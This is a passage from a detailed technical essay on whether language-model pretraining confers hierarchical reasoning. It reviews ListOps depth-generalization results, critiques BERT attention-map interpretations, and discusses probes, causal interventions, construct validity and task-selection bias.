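Longer expressions usually have more levels, more lists and more positions, so a length test combines several difficulties. The standard ListOps generator doesn't control depth, because it turns each item into another list with a fixed probability. The answer also often doesn't depend on the deepest lists.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, removed both problems. They kept every expression to at most 50 tokens and made sure an expression of depth 7 requires seven levels of calculation. They trained their models from scratch on a million expressions with up to five levels.

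| Model | Depths 1–5 | Depths 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 71% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 57% |
| Transformer | 98% | 74% |
| Transformer with relative positions | 98% | 79% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 99% |

At nesting depths seen in training, even the plain transformer nearly solved the task, including addition, since a model that only guesses on SUM can't score much above 77.5%. A transformer can therefore exceed BERT's 68.0% on expressions of similar length without training on any text. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because BERT's main training set had only 98,000 expressions and its lists could be longer.

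The average on familiar depths also gives no hint of what happens next. The first four models score 98% to 100% there and 57% to 79% on deeper expressions. Only the Neural Data Router, a modified transformer, keeps nearly all of its accuracy. Csordás and colleagues made three changes to get there. All layers share the same weights, so every operation is available at every step. A gate lets a token's vector pass through a layer unchanged until its inputs are ready:

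```
h_new = g · u + (1 − g) · h
```

Here *h* is the old vector, *u* is the layer's proposed replacement, and *g* is the gate, which lies between 0 and 1. The gate starts almost closed, at about 0.05. The third change makes attention favour the closest match. The weight on a token is the probability that it matches multiplied by the probability that no closer token does. If the two nearest candidates each match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the other gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

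Pert and colleagues also tested depth and list size separately, and found that unfamiliar depth was harder for the models than unfamiliar list size. Their training expressions had at most three levels and nine inputs per list. With up to 14 inputs per list, going from three levels to five lowered the average accuracy of their best transformer from 63.3% to 41.7%. A network that merges neighbouring tokens in pairs fell from 79.1% to 53.1%. With five levels, raising the maximum from nine inputs to 14 increased both scores by about three points.

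Having a model predict the value of every inner list doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) reports ListOps experiments with masked diffusion models, which can fill in hidden tokens in any order. The best method, which completes each level before starting the next, got every value right in 99.6% of expressions of depth 5 but only 33.0% of those of depth 6, one level beyond training.

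### Models built for nested expressions

Some recursive networks, like the latent-tree models of 2018, learn which neighbouring tokens to merge first, and one bad early merge can ruin the result. The model in *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* keeps several candidate trees and combines their results, giving higher-scoring trees more weight. After training on expressions of at most 100 tokens, it scored 86.7% on expressions of 900 to 1,000 tokens, against 37.9% for an earlier network that uses a single tree. A variant in which training signals also reach the discarded candidates scored close to 100%. Keeping many trees takes a lot of memory. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) cut memory use by a factor of 10 to 16 in *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion* and further improved the ListOps results.

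The most extreme test so far comes from Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*. Their transformer has 4,416 parameters and applies the same layer repeatedly:

1. It counts brackets, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, to find the deepest lists.
2. Attention gathers the contents of each of those lists separately.
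3. The feedforward network works like a lookup table and replaces each list with its value.
4. The model repeats this until no brackets remain.

The number of passes grows with the expression, so the theoretical limit on transformers of fixed depth doesn't apply. Ito and colleagues trained the model on expressions with one or two levels. Nine of ten training runs succeeded, and those models got every test expression right at depths from 3 to 30, including one with 41,389 tokens. Ordinary transformers that also reuse one layer failed immediately beyond the training depths, even though the researchers told them how many passes to make:

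| Model | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary looped transformer, learned positions | 98% | 37% | 7% |
| Ordinary looped transformer, rotary positions | 100% | 43% | 8% |
| Ordinary looped transformer, FIRE positions | 97% | 38% | 12% |

Each of the lower three rows comes from a single training run, because only one run in five learned the training depths well enough to count. Two levels also give a model very little to learn from. Under the same conditions, the recursive network CRvNN scored 67% at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10, although *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (2024) describes its length generalization on ListOps as exceptional.

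The successful model's lists have at most three inputs, and its design assumes explicit, correctly balanced brackets, which it counts instead of having to discover the structure. But it solves ListOps far more completely than T5 or BERT, even though it uses no text and has hardly any capacity for anything else. A high ListOps score, even at unfamiliar depths, therefore doesn't require general reasoning.

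### Current language models on nested expressions

The scores of BERT and T5 are weak evidence of what larger language models can do now. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, gave ten models 1,000 ListOps-style expressions with up to eight operations, four to eight inputs per list and numbers from 1 to 30. They also hid the same calculations in stories of about 10,000 tokens that omit the intermediate results.

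| Model | Plain expressions | Hidden in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 55.3% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 81.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% |

Unlike BERT and T5, these models received no fine-tuning on the task, so their ability came from earlier training, which may well have included ListOps or similar code. Pan and Williams excluded prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, but several of the models, including the three with the highest scores in the table, reason internally before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ran in its reasoning mode but scored only 58.4%, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the ranking. All ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on both versions.

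Limiting a model's output shows more clearly what it can do without writing out intermediate steps. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests 11 open-weight language models on chains of short Python functions, each calling the next, and allows at most eight tokens of output. Accuracy was between 88% and 100% with a single function, but no model got above 52% with four nested functions or above 15% with eight.

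The same models did much better when they could solve one level per call and use the result in the next. At depth 8, this raised the accuracy of eight Qwen, Phi and Mistral models from 1–15% to 43–99%. Mistral-Small-24B solved 70% of chains with 24 levels. Three OLMo-2 models stayed at or below 6%, probably because they were already unreliable on short chains. Most of these models therefore scored low on deep chains because they had to answer immediately. The 2023 studies of BERT and T5 also required immediate answers.

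Models that reason at length can still struggle with nesting. *CombEval* (2026) uses counting problems in which each choice depends on the previous one, with 300 problems at each depth from one to four. Accuracy fell as depth increased, even for gpt-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, though it fell less for them than for weaker models. Each extra level also adds another counting decision, so the decline doesn't come from nesting alone.

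## Evidence from inside the fine-tuned model

Accuracy scores don't show how a model gets its answers, but looking inside the model could help. If the model works out the value of each inner list before combining the values, it is doing more than applying partial rules. If the parts that do this already worked the same way before fine-tuning, the ability came from the text used in pretraining, not from the solved expressions used in fine-tuning. In their 2023 follow-up study, Ballout and colleagues looked for the inner lists' values in BERT's attention.

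### Attention maps of BERT

BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Ballout and colleagues plotted the attention weights for a few short expressions, such as this one, shown here without the digits of its inner lists:

```
[ MAX 2 3 [ MIN ... ] 1 [ FIRST ... ] 8 ]   →  8
```

They describe three stages:

- In layers 1 to 4, tokens attend to their neighbours and ignore the brackets.
- In layers 5 and 6, most tokens attend to the operation of their own list. In a longer expression with five operations, the layer 6 map splits into five blocks, one for each list.
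- In layers 7 to 12, most attention goes to the final answer, here the 8. In layer 10, the answers of the inner lists also stand out.

The researchers concluded that BERT solves the expression much as a person would, by finding the lists, reducing each to its value and then solving what is left.

Two other measures agreed with this account. One was entropy, which shows how widely a token spreads its attention weights α:

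```
H = − Σ_j α_j · log α_j
```

One measure was attention entropy, which is zero when all the attention goes to one token and highest when it is spread evenly. Layers 6 and 10 had some of the lowest values. The other measure was the similarity between the vectors of different tokens. In layer 1, the vectors for digits were similar wherever the digits appeared. In layer 12, the most similar vectors belonged to the tokens that remain once the inner lists are solved.

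### Other explanations for the maps

MAX, MIN, FIRST and LAST all return a digit that is already in the list, so "attending to the answer" means attending to an input token. In the expression above, 8 is also the largest digit in the whole expression, including its inner lists. The attention map would look much the same if BERT attended to large digits whenever an expression opened with MAX. SUM would be a better test because its result often isn't in the list, but BERT couldn't do modular addition.

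Another of their examples is more informative:

```
[ FIRST 2 3 [ MAX 1 5 6 1 2 ] 0 [ MIN 1 0 2 ] ]   →  2
```

The most attended tokens in layer 10 were 2, 3, 6, 0 and 0, which is the expression with both inner lists solved, as one would expect from a model that evaluates every inner list. But the correct answer is the first digit, so the map highlights digits from inner lists that can't affect it. BERT may have learned only to attend to large digits after MAX and small ones after MIN. For a list of plain digits, this is almost the same as solving it. The difference would show in a list like `[ MAX 2 [ MIN 9 4 ] 3 ]`, where the value to pass on is 4, not 9.

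The supporting measures are weaker evidence than they seem. Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not whether it goes to the right place. For example, a head that always attends to the next token has zero entropy. The similarity measure isn't independent of attention, because tokens that attend to the same place receive the same information and so become more alike. It is also a plain dot product, so it depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction.

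What the maps show also depends on how the researchers prepared them. BERT adds a classification token at the start of the input and a separator at the end, and these often receive a lot of attention. Ballout and colleagues hid them and rescaled the remaining weights. If the hidden tokens had 95% of the attention and a digit had 4%, the map would show that digit with 80%. BERT's output layer normally reads only the classification token, so attention from all other tokens in layer 12, the last layer, doesn't affect the answer. For that reason, it is unsurprising that the researchers found this layer's map noisy.

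They acknowledge that the layer 10 pattern is common but not universal, but they don't count how often it occurs. They could have measured how often the most attended digit in an inner list is that list's value across all 2,000 test expressions. They also didn't run the same analysis on a BERT trained on ListOps from random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why such comparisons are needed with an example in which a simple classifier that read the layers of a random BERT could predict to some extent whether film reviews were positive or negative. If a BERT trained from random weights produced the same attention maps on ListOps, the pattern would come from training on the task rather than from pretraining on text.

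### Training one layer at a time

The layer 10 maps looked clearer than the layer 12 maps, so Ballout and colleagues trained each layer separately. They froze everything else except the layer norms, which left about 7 million trainable parameters.

| Part of BERT trained | Original operations | With FIRST and LAST |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 61.6% | 95.1% |
| Layer 10 | 54.5% | 86.1% |
| Layer 12 | 52.8% | 80.8% |

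With 2,000 test expressions, the 1.7-point difference on the original operations is about one standard error, so it could be chance. The 5.3-point difference on the easier version is too large to be chance, although the researchers report no repeated runs.

Training layer 10 could work better than training layer 12 for a reason unrelated to inner lists. Training layer 12 can change only how the classification token gathers information in the last step. Training layer 10 changes the vectors of all tokens, which two more layers can then combine. If this explains the difference, training an even earlier layer might work better. Testing layers 6 and 8 would show whether layer 10 is special, but the study covers only layers 10 and 12.

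### Tic-tac-toe

The researchers also trained BERT to name the winner of a tic-tac-toe game from the nine squares written in a row, and it was right every time. When the winner had filled a horizontal line, attention went to the winning squares. For vertical and diagonal lines, it mostly didn't, though it often went to some of the winner's other marks.

If BERT does detect vertical lines, its attention maps fail to show it, so a missing pattern doesn't mean that the model isn't doing the calculation. But BERT may not need lines at all. If x always starts and play stops at the first win, counting the marks is enough:

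```
x x x | o o - | - - -     three x, two o     →  x won
x x - | o o o | x - -     three x, three o   →  o won
```

Perfect accuracy on a two-dimensional task therefore doesn't prove that a model uses two-dimensional relations, which is also a concern with the pixel sequences.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against treating attention as an explanation, using text classifiers based on LSTMs. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction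 stayed the same. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) also reports many cases in which the highest attention weights had little effect on the decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They managed to train complete models that made the same predictions with different attention, but the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.905 with ordinary attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative attention. Ordinary attention therefore contains information about which words matter.

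Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their reply to Jain and Wallace, they advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Ballout and colleagues overstate this reply when they cite it as claiming to disprove Jain and Wallace. The BERT maps offer a plausible explanation, but the claim that BERT solves inner lists before outer ones needs a faithful one.

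*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism. BERT has 144 heads in 12 successive layers, which probably makes its attention harder to interpret. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when the model didn't mix information between words before applying attention. By layer 10, BERT has mixed information between tokens nine times, so the vector for an "8" may contain much more than that digit.

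*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) states that neither side of the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions had definitive theoretical support. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the model. It describes earlier work in which most of BERT's heads contributed little to accuracy on language tasks, and the heads with the highest attention weights weren't always the important ones. On ListOps, one could remove the layer 10 heads that attend to the answers of inner lists and check whether accuracy falls more than when other heads are removed.

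### Probing for the value of an inner list

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, used probes on recurrent networks that evaluate nested arithmetic. For each strategy a network might follow, they worked out what its memory should contain after each symbol and tested whether a probe could find it. The same method suits BERT, where a probe could try to predict the value of each inner list from the vector of its operation or closing bracket.

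The risk is that the probe learns to solve the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the probe on a control task, in which every word gets a random label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. They tested two probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
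|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The second probe can memorize almost any labelling, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but the choice of control matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a random label can reduce the control to trivial memorization. This would certainly be true of ListOps, which has only 17 symbols.

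A ListOps control should account for the obvious shortcut of guessing 9 after MAX and 0 after MIN. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, that its probes might detect only a vector's position in the chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. For ListOps, a researcher could shuffle the values among inner lists with the same operation and number of inputs. Guessing from the operation would then work equally well on the real and shuffled values, so any higher accuracy on the real ones would have to come from the contents of the list.

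### Swapping one value for another

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*, where *D* is the digit's position:

```
digit  =  floor(N / B^D) mod B

N = 255, B = 16, D = 1   →   floor(255 / 16) mod 16  =  15
```

The models got 99.8% of new combinations right. Probes at the token for *D* could predict *B^D* perfectly and the quotient *N / B^D* almost perfectly, which suggested that the models followed the formula step by step. But probes could already recover part of this information before the models had any training.

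The researchers then replaced the information that the output positions read from the *D* token with the corresponding information from another prompt. A different *N* or *B* in that prompt never changed the answer, although it should have if the output had been reading the quotient there. With a different *D*, the answer switched to that of the other prompt 99.8% of the time. The quotient was present at that token, but the output used only the digit position from it. Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the models calculate the quotient elsewhere.

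A similar test on BERT could use the operations it can solve:

```
Original expression              [ MAX 4 [ MIN 7 9 8 ] 5 ]   →  7
Replacement from                         [ MIN 6 9 8 ]       →  should become 6
Replacement from                         [ MAX 2 7 3 ]       →  should stay 7
```

The researcher would replace the vector of one token in the inner list, such as the operation, at one layer and then run the remaining layers. Replacing the whole list in an early layer would be uninformative because it amounts to changing the input. The third line is needed because it changes the operation and most of the digits but keeps the value. If both replacements give the expected answer, the vector probably holds the list's value and the model uses it.

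A failed replacement would be harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other parts of a network can compensate for a change, and that some causal methods also produce convincing explanations of random networks. The BERT trained from random weights would also be a useful comparison here.

### The same analysis before fine-tuning

These tests can show where an ability came from only if researchers also run them on the model before fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) makes this comparison for a large language model that became better at tracking entities and their properties after fine-tuning on arithmetic problems. The same components tracked entities before and after fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came from one step working better. This supports the idea that fine-tuning on one task can strengthen an ability the model already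 has.

In BERT, the layer 6 pattern is the most likely to have existed before fine-tuning. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites earlier findings that a transformer language model's attention follows grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers, and that some BERT heads specialize in particular relations. A head that originally linked words in a sentence could now be linking digits to their operations.

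An easy way to check this would be to give the same expressions to BERT before fine-tuning. If the blocks were already there, text pretraining would have taught BERT to group tokens into lists, though not necessarily to work out the lists' values. If the blocks appeared only after fine-tuning, they would not support the claim that BERT learned this part of the reasoning from text.

### What small transformers learn from ListOps

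Transformers trained on ListOps alone show which representations can develop without text. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover et al., 2025) measured how large a model had to be to learn each operation, using tiny models trained on expressions with at most two levels and three inputs per list. MAX and MIN needed the smallest models. Modular addition on its own needed about ten times as many parameters, but far fewer when the models learned it together with an easier operation. For instance, training on modular multiplication as well cut the required size by a factor of 3.6 on average, provided the modulus wasn't prime.

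The number embeddings of models trained on addition alone showed little structure. Models that also learned multiplication separated odd from even numbers and grouped numbers by their remainders. When models learned MAX, MEDIAN and addition together, structure appeared in the embeddings before accuracy on addition rose. The researchers also replaced the addition table with a random one, so that number properties were no longer useful. Learning MAX and MEDIAN at the same time then made the task harder instead of easier.

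In another experiment, models that trained on addition and multiplication, then gradually shifted to addition alone, reached over 95% accuracy. Models trained only on addition stayed at about 15%. Both and colleagues conclude that the structured embeddings caused the improvement. But the whole network carried over from one stage to the next, so the attention and feedforward layers may also have contributed.

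A model can therefore learn useful number structure from the easy ListOps operations themselves. Finding that structure in a fine-tuned BERT wouldn't show that it came from text, even though models can also learn periodic number features from text. These experiments are weaker evidence about whether a model works out inner lists internally, because their models wrote out each intermediate result. BERT also trained on addition alongside easier operations, but it had to answer in one pass and still couldn't add.

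The small bracket-counting model by Ito and colleagues is the clearest example of a transformer that solves inner lists internally. After each pass, the value of a solved list is at the position of its operation, and the list's other positions are blank. The researchers designed one version by hand and compared it with trained ones. The trained models learned exactly the same weights for counting brackets. Their attention weights often differed from the design, but they still solved every test expression, so even in a model this small, the same procedure can work with different attention weights.

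## From a higher score to a claim about reasoning

Suppose someone trains T5 on ListOps from pretrained and from random weights, tunes both versions properly, and finds that the pretrained one scores 15 points higher, a gain that no other pretraining data matches. Then text pretraining has raised the score. To conclude that T5 learned hierarchical reasoning from text, we would also need to show that the higher score reflects that ability.

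### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the trait it is named for. Kearns takes this idea from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). He complains that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities.

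Ballout and colleagues (2023) say openly that they name the abilities "based on the goal that each dataset was created for". Nangia and Bowman built ListOps to test parsing, so under this naming a higher score counts as better parsing. But a test may not measure what its designers intended, and a model can get 36% of LRA ListOps right from the first operation alone.

Researchers often treat a higher benchmark score as evidence of a broader ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers consider GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems,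 generally valid for school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". Inferring "general reasoning" from tasks with nested lists and small pictures is a larger leap than that.

Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these two standard checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as those on other reasoning benchmarks. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of overall model quality, which could make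 all capability benchmarks look alike.

The format result is a reason not to read much into joint gains on ListOps and pixel sequences. In both tasks, a model reads a long row of symbols and chooses one of ten classes. Anything that makes this kind of training easier could raise both scores, even if the tasks share no reasoning.

Whether a higher score shows reasoning also depends on what "reasoning" means. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define it as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on intermediate results. Because transformers that answer in one pass have limited depth, they want researchers to judge written reasoning instead of final answers. By that standard, no score in the 2023 study could be evidence of reasoning. This seems too strict for ListOps, where the nesting is limited. Still, Ballout and colleagues don't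 define "general reasoning", so it is hard to say what result would count against their claim.

### Four claims of increasing strength

A transfer gain could support any of four claims, and each one predicts something that the weaker ones don't.

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining helps on this task | A matched gain on new examples from the same generator |
| Pretraining helps on tasks of this type | Gains on other nested tasks, such as logical formulas or nested function calls, and smaller gains on flat tasks of the same length |
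| Pretraining supplies a reusable procedure | Accuracy that holds up at unfamiliar depths, fast learning of a new operation, and the same internal steps before and after fine-tuning |
| Pretraining supplies general reasoning | Gains on many kinds of reasoning task, larger where a task needs more steps, and little gain where it needs no reasoning |

Evidence for the claim in one row doesn't establish the claim in the next. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that, in AI evaluation generally, a result can justify several limited conclusions without justifying the chain of inference built from them. For instance, a model could gain on both ListOps and logical formulas because training on text had taught it to attend to nearby tokens. Those gains would support the claim about a type of task but wouldn't test the claim about a procedure.

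Of the predictions in the table, researchers most often leave out the last. If pretraining helps just as much where there is nothing to reason about, the gains elsewhere are poor evidence of reasoning. Luo and Shen's experiment with random picture labels tested this, though they didn't design it to, and pretraining helped GPT-2 greatly.

### Which task should gain most?

If language models learn hierarchical reasoning from text, their accuracy should improve most on tasks where hierarchy matters most. Ballout and colleagues chose ListOps because its designers had modelled it on parsing in language, and they describe image classification as the task farthest from language. By their account, accuracy should therefore improve more on ListOps than on image classification.

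| Gain in percentage points | ListOps | Images |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 2023 study | +25.9 | +14.3 |
| BERT, 2023 study | +24.0 | +13.3 |
| BART, 2023 study | +23.0 | +17.9 |
| GPT-2, 2023 study | +3.7 | +17.8 |
| GPT-2, matched | −1.3 | +5.8 |
| Pythia 70M, matched | +1.9 | +14.9 |

The first four rows compare each pretrained model with the best from-scratch transformer that Ballout and colleagues list, using their shorter ListOps expressions. The last two rows come from the matched comparisons by Rothermel and colleagues and by Amos and colleagues. In both, accuracy rose on the image tasks and barely changed on ListOps, which is the opposite of what the claim about hierarchy predicts.

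A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that GPT-2 and Pythia read from left to right, while the three models with large ListOps gains all have an encoder that sees the whole expression. But the first four rows of the table aren't matched, and an encoder that sees both ends of a list may be better at ListOps whatever weights it starts from. Settling this would require a matched test of T5 or BERT, which is missing.

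The matched models also had to learn new input symbols, so they couldn't use whatever they had learned from text about "max" or "7". This may well have lowered their accuracy on ListOps. But it doesn't justify the broad claim, because an ability that disappears when someone renames the symbols isn't very general. Pretraining did help on the pixel sequences, which also came in through a new input layer.

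I expect the reply about modular sums to matter more. If both versions of a model fail at SUM_MOD, that failure caps both scores and could hide a real difference in how they handle brackets. GPT-2, at about 57%, may already have been close to the cap, but Pythia, at 41% to 43%, was not. Separate scores for MAX, MIN and MED would settle the question with little extra work.

Two tasks are weak evidence of a pattern, since a one-point gain on ListOps isn't comparable to a one-point gain on an image task. A better test would use several nested and several flat tasks with the same length and answer format. The stack experiment by Shinnick and colleagues comes closer to this because it has separate scores for chained and unchained questions.

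### How much a gain should change anyone's mind

A prediction can come true and still be weak evidence, if a rival explanation predicted the same thing. Take two explanations of a transfer gain. One is that text supplies general reasoning. The other is that text supplies weights that are easier to train. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first makes a gain on some new task 90% likely and the second makes it 80% likely:

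```
new odds  =  old odds × P(gain | general reasoning) / P(gain | easier optimization)
          =  old odds × 0.90 / 0.80
          =  old odds × 1.125
```

If these are the only two explanations, someone who starts with a 20% probability of general reasoning (odds of 1 to 4) ends up at 22% after one gain. The size of the gain helps distinguish the explanations only if they predict different sizes. Three gains on three tasks would bring the probability to about 26%, and even that assumes the gains are independent, which they aren't when they come from the same models and the same research group.

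The pattern across tasks can change the probability of the claim more. Suppose that images gain more than ListOps 30% of the time if text supplies general reasoning, including reasoning over hierarchies, and 60% of the time if it only makes training easier. Seeing that pattern halves the odds of the claim, so a probability of 20% falls to 11%. Now suppose the replies about reading direction and new symbols are good, and the pattern was 55% likely even if text does supply reasoning. The odds are then multiplied by 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92, and 20% falls only to 19%. Good replies can make the matched results nearly worthless as evidence against the claim, but they can't make them evidence for it.

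These numbers are made up, and both explanations could be partly true. The calculation is still useful because it requires an estimate of how likely the result would have been if the favoured explanation were wrong, which papers on transfer rarely discuss.

### Three tasks out of how many?

A claim of generality extends to untested tasks, so it depends on how researchers chose the tasks they tested. *The Benchmark Lottery* calls the effect of this choice task selection bias. BigBird ranks first on the full Long Range Arena, but the plain transformer ranks first without the image-path task, and the Sparse Transformer ranks first if ListOps is left out instead. The paper also compares about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

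The transfer gain is just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. In the matched test of Pythia on five LRA tasks, the average gain was 14.5 points for images and film reviews, but 3.8 for ListOps and the line-tracing task Pathfinder. Either pair could seem like a test of general transfer, because each mixes two kinds of data.

Ballout and colleagues wanted a variety of tasks and explain what each one was for, so they don't seem to have picked tasks because the results were favorable. But three tasks are very few. If pretraining helped on only half of all non-language tasks, three drawn at random would all show a gain one time in eight. Two of their three also come from the same benchmark.

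### The case for a common cause

The variety of tasks supports the broader reading better than the size of any one gain does. Nested arithmetic, pictures and proteins have almost nothing in common on the surface. A single shared cause is a simpler explanation than three separate ones involving brackets, brightness levels and amino acids, which would all have to favour models trained on text by coincidence.

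I think this argument is right, at least for pixel sequences, where the matched comparisons confirm that text gives models something that isn't specific to language. But it doesn't identify the shared cause of the gains. Weights of a convenient size, attention that already finds earlier copies of a token, and gradients that agree across examples aren't specific to language either. They explain the spread of the gains across tasks rather better than reasoning does, because they would also help with tasks that need no reasoning.

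Kearns describes a similar problem in the study of benchmark scores. Researchers who look for the hidden factor behind a model's results on many tests easily find a dominant one and are tempted to call it general ability. In his analysis, that factor was mostly a proxy for the number of parameters, which shows that a common factor can be real but mislabeled.

Ballout and colleagues also explain GPT-2's uneven results in a way that weakens their own case. They suggest that a model can classify a picture correctly even when it misses some pixels, whereas ListOps requires it to remember every token in order. This overstates what ListOps requires, but if they are right about pictures, the image gain, which is the one that remained after matching, is weaker evidence of reasoning than the ListOps gain.

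### Recent studies that draw the same inference

Researchers still often make this inference, now with larger models and much better controls. The closest parallel is *Learning to See Before Seeing* by Han, Tong and colleagues (2025). They pretrained language models on text alone, connected them to a vision encoder (a network that turns pictures into vectors), trained the combination on images with text, and tested it on questions about pictures. They conclude that text, above all code, maths and academic writing, gives a model a reasoning ability that doesn't depend on the type of data.

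In a much more extensive experiment than the 2023 study, researchers varied the text while holding its quantity fixed. They trained sixteen models with 3 billion parameters, each on a single source such as code, law or literature. In other runs, they raised the share of reasoning-heavy text from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Scores on questions that rely on reasoning rose with that share. This happened with three different vision encoders, so the effect doesn't depend on one encoder.

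The link to reasoning is less certain. Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. It rated 4.5% logically sound when the pretraining text contained no code reasoning and 9.5% when it was all code reasoning, so the share roughly doubled, but from a very low level. The explanations also became six times as long, and Han and colleagues concede that part of this may be a transfer of style.

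Their largest experiment allows a pattern test that they don't discuss. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. By their classification, reasoning text made up about 33% of one model's training data and 52% of the other's.

| Type of question | Less reasoning text | More reasoning text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (mostly perception) | 46.9% | 49.6% | 2.7 points |
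| Reading text and charts (mostly perception) | 21.5% | 23.6% | 2.1 points |
| Knowledge (mostly reasoning) | 28.4% | 29.0% | 0.7 points |
| Vision-centric (mostly reasoning) | 46.3% | 46.6% | 0.3 points |

The extra reasoning text helped most on the questions they associate with perception and hardly at all on those they associate with reasoning. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, because each mixture was run only once. The second model was also better at predicting text, and a general improvement in language modeling would explain the table at least as well as a transferable reasoning ability would.

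In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an already trained model that handles text and images, and taught it to play the arcade game Snake by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Its scores on picture-based maths and other questions rose, which they took as a sign of transferable reasoning skills. In separate runs, they marked random moves as correct or used ordinary supervised training on the same game data.

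| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Maths | Geometry | Arithmetic in 3D block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Snake, random labels | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Snake, supervised | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |
| Snake, reinforcement learning | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |

The random-label run is a strong control. That model was trained on the same kind of game and the same kind of answer, but it gained almost nothing, so the result must come from learning something about playing well, not from extra training or a tidier answer format.

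The maths score, however, rose by only 1.7 points, and about 70% of the total gain comes from the block scenes. Other training seems to raise scores on those scenes too. MM-Eureka, which another group trained from the same Qwen model on maths problems, scored 79.3% on them. The game prompts also included some maths, in advice such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, and without that advice the maths gain shrank to 0.3 points.

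Whether a gain looks general also depends on which remote tasks are tested. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that training on the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris improved performance on planning, other games and a simulated shopping task, but not on the maths problems of GSM8K or the database questions of BIRD. If only the first three had been tested, the result could have been reported as general transfer.

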